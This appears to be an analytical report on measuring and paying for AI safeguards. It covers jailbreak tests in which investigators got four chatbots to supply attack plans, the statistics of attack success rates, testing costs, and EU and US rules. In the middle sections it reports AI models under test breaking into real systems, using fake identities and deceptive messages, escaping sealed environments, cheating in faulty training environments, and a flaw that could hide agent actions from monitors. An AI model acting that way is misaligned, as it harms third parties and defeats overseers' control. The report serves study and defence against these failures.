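Newer versions are not always safer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new approach to sensitive prompts, which it called "safe completions". Kaun reports that in an earlier CCDH test on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4.

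Refusing a user's request does not remove the threat that the user may pose. OpenAI banned an account in June 2025 over use linked to violence, and eight months later its owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had not told the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Security Management reports that the attacker had meanwhile opened a second account. A victim's family has sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT assisted the attack and that the company knew of the planning. Account monitoring had detected the danger, but the ban achieved little. A lower threshold for referrals might have helped, but OpenAI would also have reported more people to the police for writing a violent story or a bitter joke.

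### Four platforms in under 12 hours

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covertly tested whether they could get past refusals by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators still jailbroke all four with what GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* calls common techniques, and in under 12 hours each platform had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO released the report on 18 November 2026 but withheld the prompts and methods.

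The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to help plan a mass-casualty attack with explosives and two to help plan an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). They assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked them by doing research, conducting surveillance and consulting experts. GAO judged the plans largely viable but noted that a real attack would also depend on factors other than the information the platforms supplied.

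Each platform was tested only once, and a single failure does not rule out a failure chance as low as 5%. All four failures together are stronger evidence. If the platforms are equally vulnerable and each has a chance p of failing its test, the chance that all four fail is p⁴, which is 5% when p is about 47%. Investigators as skilled as these would therefore probably succeed on such platforms about half the time or more. But nobody can rank the four platforms from these tests. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons.

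Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline without a model and so could not measure uplift. This objection is hard to dismiss, because GAO acknowledges that the information was not new and claims only that the platforms could combine it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To test that claim, GAO would have had to give equally skilled investigators the same assignment with only a search engine and time both groups. OpenAI likewise asked GAO to clarify where details in the plans had come from, and GAO referred to its description of methods. Still, the missing baseline affects only the estimate of added danger, not the finding that four companies' products gave answers that their own safeguards should have stopped.

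All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

| Company | Reply to GAO | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It assumes that any single protection can fail and therefore uses several | Why the layers together did not stop the investigators |
| Google | Its policy forbids dangerous use, and it expects users to comply | What happens when users do not comply |
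| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind three answers that fell short of its policies | Whether Astra would resist prompts written for Astra |
| SpaceXAI | GAO used paid US accounts, which have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones | How it would treat an attacker who buys a subscription |

OpenAI's check is useful for confirming a repair, but real attackers would not keep sending prompts that a new model refuses.

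The failures may have been rare. According to Kevin Walsh of GAO, one company's representatives discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency and classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. FedScoop does not name the company. If it was OpenAI, its three unsatisfactory answers would mean that the guardrails failed on about 1% of the prompts. This is a guess, but it shows how a company can truthfully report that its model handled almost every prompt well even though an investigator got what he was after.

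### Why small failure rates matter

Let p be the chance that a single attempt gets past the guardrails. As with the run of clean test conversations, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
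|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a guardrail becomes ten times as reliable, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts. This may be enough to stop someone who types prompts by hand and gives up after an evening, but a program can send 1,000 prompts overnight. The company can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after five refused requests, a user with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 5% chance of success per account and needs 20 accounts to make 100 attempts. This limit only works if opening another account is difficult.

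The formula assumes that p is the same every time. Suppose instead that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average is still 1%, but a user who wants one particular answer gains nothing from asking again, because the chance of getting it stays at 1% even after 100 attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report results between these extremes. They sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded. A previous study had reported that single attempts at the same requests succeeded 31% of the time. If every request had had a 31% chance each time, practically all would have succeeded within 50 attempts, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

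Each refusal also gives attackers a clue about what to change, so their hundredth attempt may be more likely to work than their first. In that case, the formula would underestimate the danger. A company can check for this in its red-teaming logs by comparing success rates early and late in each session.

An attacker who wants a slur or a leaflet needs only one answer from the model, but one who wants to build a complicated weapon needs many. This is why Anthropic's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions.

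### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers often summarise such tests as an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this usually means the share of goals an attacker reaches, with any number of attempts at each, not the share of attempts that succeed, as the name suggests. They say two rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and measure those quantities validly.

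They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% on the old drug are alive after three, the comparison does not show that the new drug is better. Research on jailbreaks contains similar comparisons. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival method. For each goal, its own method had 392 answers to choose from, while the rival had one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could have produced a gap this large.

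Plain repetition achieved a success rate of 83%, close to the 88% that an earlier study reported for the best of 17 sophisticated methods on the same model. The two studies judged success with different software, so the comparison is rough. Even so, anyone who presents a new attack should first show that it works better than asking the same question 50 times.

The same difficulty applies to the tests of violent requests.

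| Test | What it counts | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN | Single responses | Actionable help after signs of violent intent | From under half of responses to all of them |
| GAO | One investigation per platform | Information usable in an attack | 4 of 4 |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Models | One complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, or under 90 points of 100 | 3 in 5 |

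CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which stated the user's intentions openly. A model fails the test if it gives a single complete answer. Correct measurements of the same chatbot can give very different results, depending on how failures are counted. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help to 1% of prompts, independently of each other. Counting single responses would give a failure rate of 1%. An investigator who sent it 300 prompts would have a 95% chance of getting help at least once. If the British test included 100 questions on mass-casualty subjects, the chatbot would have a 63% chance of failing it.

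The second condition, valid measurement, depends first on the choice of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely cited set of 160 "harmful" requests and found one that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly permitted in two. Answering permitted requests raises a model's attack success rate even though the model is behaving properly.

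Then somebody has to judge the answers, usually another model, and it may judge two chatbots differently. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it also counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers.

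| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes counted (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers counted as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would choose Chatbot A although the two are equally safe. This is a realistic danger, since researchers have found that judges often mistook one typical safe response of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models. If people recheck a sample of answers from each chatbot, they can estimate TPR and FPR separately for each and solve the equation for α:

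α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For Chatbot B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, which is correct. The chatbot company should ask a supplier for these two error rates and the number of attempts per goal along with any attack success rate.

### From an elicited slur to graver dangers

When a chatbot produces a slur, it shows that the refusal training is incomplete, and the same training is usually the first defence against graver requests. It does not show that the chatbot would help with a biological weapon just as readily, because the developer may have added further defences for only a few subjects. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, cover only weapons of mass destruction, so they would not block a slur even if they worked perfectly.

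How much a slur should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often it appears in badly protected systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all chatbots have weak protection against biological misuse. A determined user can get a slur from 95% of these and from 80% of the well-protected ones. After seeing such a slur, the probability that the chatbot is weakly protected is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%

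If a chatbot has a 50% chance of being weakly protected, seeing it produce a slur after a jailbreak hardly changes that probability, because almost every system will produce one eventually. But if 40% of weakly protected chatbots produce a slur in response to a plain request, and only 10% of the others do, seeing a chatbot do so would raise the probability to 80%. A jailbroken slur is therefore weak evidence about graver dangers, while compliance with a plain request may indicate that the developer took little trouble over safety in general.

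A failure like Grok's also raises a concern about how a company tests its updates. If an update that nobody has tested properly can restore old instructions, it might also switch off a filter that blocks weapons-related content. That risk depends on whether the instructions and the filter go through the same release process, which an outside auditor could check without asking the chatbot any dangerous questions.

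Tests on the most serious subjects support the idea that protection is uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests developers' safeguards, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. However, its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. This ratio means little without the underlying times, because a fortyfold increase could be from 15 minutes to ten hours or from one working day to eight weeks. It also compares only two models, and AISI reports rising effort only for certain models and types of request. According to BABL AI's summary, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, the remaining weaknesses are particularly outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse. Slurs are well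 outside those areas, and the explosives and power grids in GAO's tests may be too.

The differences between companies are large too, as the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions, which meets much of Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition. The testers' estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold between models. They found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

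This is consistent with the British finding that every system has a universal jailbreak, because a search with a limited budget can miss one that government experts would find with more time. A cost of $14,000 would deter most people acting on impulse, but not a well-funded group. An attacker can also choose the cheapest of the four models, provided it is capable enough for the task. The chatbot company therefore has to test slurs, incitement and weapons separately, and repeat all three tests when its supplier changes the model or its own staff change the instructions.

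## What assessment, delay and legal compliance cost

Repeating three sets of tests after every change takes money, staff and time. The chatbot company bears most of this burden, but some falls on its customers and outsiders. The available figures vary in quality.

| Cost | Who pays | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers, outside evaluators, and strangers whose systems a test damages | Measured for benchmarks, mostly estimated for trials with people |
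| Staff | Developers, and customers who wait longer for new features | Self-reported headcounts, estimated costs |
| Delay | Developers and their customers | Self-reported lengths, estimated costs |
| Legal compliance | Companies that supply AI systems and companies that use them | Estimates from before the main duties apply |

### What a test costs

The most detailed public prices are for tests of agents, AI systems that use software tools and work through a task in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, collects prices for several benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but a multi-step safety test of an agent would use computing power in much the same way. The table adds two red-teaming figures from Anthropic's work on classifiers.

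| Purchase | Price | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on GAIA, a test for general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 | Measured |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 | Estimated from prices per paper |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 | Measured |
| The same tests, eight times each | about $320,000 | Estimated |
| Rewards in Anthropic's first bounty programme | $95,000 | Self-reported |
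| 1,736 hours of red-teaming at an assumed £50 an hour | about £87,000 | Estimated |

Repeated runs matter because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

Showing that a failure is rare takes many more runs. The $40,000 paid for 21,730 attempts, or about $1.84 each. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below p takes about 3/p clean attempts. If each attempt costs c, then

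cost ≈ 3c / p

At $1.84 per attempt, showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 costs about $55,000, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 costs about $550,000.

A chatbot conversation costs less to run than an agent's task. If each conversation costs the chatbot company 10p, it would spend £30,000 on the 300,000 failure-free conversations it needs to bound the failure rate at 1 in 100,000. Having annotators check the answers would cost another £600,000, at six minutes per answer and £20 an hour. Screening the answers with a classifier would save most of the annotation cost.

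Prices also change as models improve. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but running the best model available became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because newer models are larger and write out longer reasoning.

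If testing this year's best model costs $10,000, then at these rates testing an equally capable model next year would cost $1,000 to $2,000, while testing next year's best model would cost $30,000 to $180,000. Safety testers usually have to pay the higher price because new dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the best models. The estimate of 3 to 18 times is rough, since only seven models set a record on the science benchmark and five on each of the others. Across models of all scores, benchmark costs were flat or rising.

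Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly costs millions of dollars a year. He pointed out that the same capabilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use. If evaluators waited until the tests were affordable, many people could already afford to use the capabilities the tests were meant to warn about.

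A team that budgets from the cost of a published experiment can also greatly underestimate the cost of the whole project. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) compared their guardrail for agents with eight other defences, using six benchmarks and three models. The guardrail reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27–31% to 4–9%. They estimate that this comparison cost about $14,000 in computing, while the whole project, including development and further experiments, cost about $80,000, nearly six times as much, excluding salaries.

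Kachuee and colleagues have not released the guardrail's exact prompts, because attackers could use them to practise. Outsiders who want to check the result would need special access or have to write their own version of the prompts. Hugging Face recommends sharing full test records so that others do not pay for the same evaluation again. Sharing works well for ordinary benchmarks, but records of successful attacks are often too dangerous to publish, so some duplicated spending on safety tests is probably unavoidable.

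Uplift trials cost more because they need human participants. The eight-week biology trial by Hong and colleagues had 153. If each had worked 20 hours a week at $25 an hour (both figures are assumptions), their time would have cost about $610,000, excluding laboratories, materials and supervision. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that to 80% would have required roughly four times as many participants, whose time would have cost about $2.4 million.

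According to Hugging Face, developers spend $50 million to $100 million on training a frontier model, so even $320,000 for repeated benchmarks adds less than 1% to the cost. A university group or a newspaper may be unable to test the model at all at that price. If only developers can afford reliable tests, outsiders will have to rely on results from companies that want to sell the models.

### When a test does damage

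In 2026, several tests harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

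OpenAI reported a similar case at its testing partner Irregular, where OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta blamed another incident on a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access on purpose. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the Institute recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models used fake identities and deceptive messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Because the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, the figures are weak evidence about which model is more dangerous. The Institute and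 GitHub had to remove what the models left behind and notify the users involved, and the price of a test does not include this clean-up.

A test cut off from the internet may underestimate what a model can do, because real attackers are online. A source told Axios that some test environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures. Sealing a test is also difficult. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment during an evaluation by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

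Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after asking its testing partners to adopt stricter practices. It asked them to run tests without internet access by default and to have the model look for ways out of the test environment before the real test starts. Partners should also check that each task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the exercise. During the test, a monitor should watch the model continuously and stop any run that goes beyond its limits.

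The wording of a test can also contribute to an accident. In the July incidents, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have made the model less likely to treat the systems it found as real. Partners should therefore write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Changing that sentence costs almost nothing, but the extra monitoring and supervision will make each test more expensive, and small evaluators will find that hardest to afford.

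Spending on tests does not guarantee that they detect the problem. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty exercise that cannot be solved by permitted means.

### Moving staff to safety work

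In early April, before the July incidents, Anthropic also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

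Assuming an engineer costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 150 engineers cost $15 million for three months. Anthropic would have paid their salaries anyway, so the real loss is what they would have built in that time. Customers bear part of this loss because they wait longer for new features.

Shortages of staff can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards for success. If an environment is faulty, the model may learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in training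 for longer.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment exaggerates the danger of ordinary training because all 80 environments had a known weakness, but it is still good evidence that checking environments can prevent expensive problems later.

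Monitoring also requires staff. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's new tools should alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Keeping one person on duty at all hours requires at least five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays.

False alarms add to the cost. At Hugging Face's price of $2.50 an hour for a high-end GPU, a training run on 10,000 GPUs costs $25,000 an hour. If a false alarm stopped that run for four hours, the company would lose about $100,000 of computing time. That loss would tempt the company to make the monitor less sensitive, much as too many wrongly blocked requests tempt a company to raise its classifier's cut-off.

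### Pauses and a shelved release

After OpenAI's agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its work on new models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first pause in August, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) covered similar measures at Anthropic.

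OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

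| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
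| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September |

The companies reported how long the pauses lasted, but the cost is much harder to establish. If 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour stood idle for 11 days, the loss would be $6.6 million. This figure may be too high, because a company can use its computers for other work during a pause. But it leaves out lost sales, which could be far larger if customers move to a competitor. A shelved release can cost more than a pause because the company has already paid to train the model, although it may be able to reuse some of the work in a later one.

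OpenAI used part of the September pause to look for weaknesses. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it built offline environments and had its strongest models try to escape. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them to reach the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring. Some of the time spent on the pause therefore went into making training safer.

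### Who benefits from one company's caution

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. OpenAI paid for the search, but everyone who installs the update benefits, including OpenAI's competitors.

Many precautions benefit society overall but lose money for the company that pays for them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company £10 million and prevents £30 million of expected harm, of which only £6 million would have fallen on the company. Society gains £20 million overall, but the company loses £4 million, so it will not buy the safeguard if it considers only its own profit.

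Competition makes delay more expensive. In another invented example, a company that delays a model by a month loses £20 million because customers switch to a competitor. If the competitor delays too, customers have less reason to switch, and the loss falls to £2 million. Both companies might accept a joint delay, but neither wants to wait alone or rely on a promise it cannot check. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it now supports coordinated and verifiable limits on the pace of development. A competitor might suspect that a leading company favours such limits to protect its lead, so outsiders would need to verify that every company was complying.

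However, caution can pay for itself because incidents are expensive. Suppose better isolation of tests costs £2 million and reduces the chance of a £50 million incident from 20% to 5%. The expected saving is 0.15 × £50 million = £7.5 million. The events of 2026 show how such costs arise. OpenAI stopped training twice, reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. US lawmakers also stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

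This argument is strongest for cheap precautions against likely incidents, such as checking that a test environment is sealed. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth £1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage, the expected harm is £100 million a year, but its owners' expected loss is at most £1 million. They would have little financial reason to spend £10 million on prevention, even if it removed the danger.

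### European duties and unfinished standards

A law can reduce the competitive problem by making all companies pay for the same precautions. The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations.

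The EU AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Suppliers of these systems must reduce risk until they judge what remains acceptable, and must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no number for either and leaves the methods largely to technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a standard that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duty.

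The standards are late. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 2 December, reports that the Commission had published the reference to the first one, EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management systems, which are how a company organises and documents its work. A company that follows the standard can be presumed to meet its quality management duty, but it would still need a way to decide whether a particular error rate is acceptable.

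Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Act now applies in stages.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
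| Documentation and copyright policies for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates do not depend on when the standards appear, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them. That would be hardest for companies with few lawyers, because they would have to interpret words like "appropriate" themselves and defend their interpretation to the authorities.

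The delay also exempts some systems. Generally, if a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only if the company significantly changes the system's design afterwards. A company could therefore release a recruitment tool in November 2027 and avoid duties that would apply to a competitor releasing a similar tool a month later. For a system based on a language model, people may well disagree about whether a new model or a new set of instructions is a significant change.

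The chatbot company would probably not face the high-risk duties for a general public chatbot, but it already has to tell users they are talking to an AI system. If it later sells a version that sorts job applications, those duties could apply.

### Estimates of compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost an additional €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The figure is a forecast, since the duties do not yet apply, and a news article is weaker evidence than the Commission's own calculation. It covers only spending beyond what a company would have spent anyway, so a medical device maker that already has a quality management system might pay less than a start-up that has to create one.

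The figure is also per system. A company with ten similar systems might reuse much of its paperwork, while a company with only one has to pay for everything at once. The same €40,400 bill would affect the two companies compared below very differently, assuming each has one system.

| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue at €40,400 |
|---|---|
| €500,000 | 8.1% |
| €10 million | 0.4% |
| €1 billion | 0.004% |

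Critics of uniform duties argue that fixed compliance costs favour large companies and could drive small competitors out of the market. Supporters reply that a faulty recruitment tool harms a rejected applicant just as much when a small company made it. Both points are valid. Lighter paperwork, free test tools or public help with audits would reduce the burden on small firms without exempting them from the duty to control the risk. Clear standards would also help, because small firms could follow a published method instead of paying consultants to invent one.

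Companies that buy AI systems also bear some of the costs. Mills says they cannot pass all the compliance risk to their suppliers, so they have to check the systems they buy. Mills also notes that the later deadline gives companies more time but does not make compliance cheaper. A company that waits for better standards may avoid paying to redo work, but could then face a shortage of qualified advisers just before the deadline.

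### Audits without an agreed measure

American states have put more emphasis on auditors. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which will ensure that somebody examines a company. California has opted for a registry of auditors, which helps companies and the public identify who is qualified to do the work. Neither measure on its own determines how much risk an auditor should accept.

Annual audits can also go out of date within months. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. An audit in July would have examined a company whose most capable public model was about to change. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as whether it tests every update, than to judging the safety of a particular model.

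Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord with President Trump in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord might still ease the competitive problem if the companies publish enough for outsiders to see who keeps the promises. A company that broke them would risk its reputation, but not a fine like the EU's, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices.

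Whether auditors can certify safety depends on what they are asked to confirm. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. An auditor of the chatbot company could likewise confirm that it kept a risk register, ran 300,000 test conversations and repeated its tests after each update. The auditor could also have independent annotators relabel a sample and report how often their labels matched the company's.

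To certify that the chatbot is "safe", an auditor would need an agreed definition of a slur, a valid test and a maximum acceptable number of slurs. If the company chose all three, a second auditor who chose differently could reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. For catastrophic misuse, the auditor would also have to judge estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how many of them will succeed. Expertise would help with those estimates, but even a licensed auditor would still be relying on estimates rather than measurements.

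Outside reviewers can find specific faults without an agreed measure of overall risk. In a 2026 pilot review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the repairs.

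A useful audit report would therefore list the claims the auditor checked, the method and date of each check, and any claims the auditor accepted on the company's word. For the chatbot, the auditor might confirm that no slur appeared in 300,000 conversations under the company's definition, but give no opinion on whether hostile users could obtain one. Buyers and regulators could compare two such reports more easily than two certificates with the word "safe", if both companies used the same definition and a similar test.
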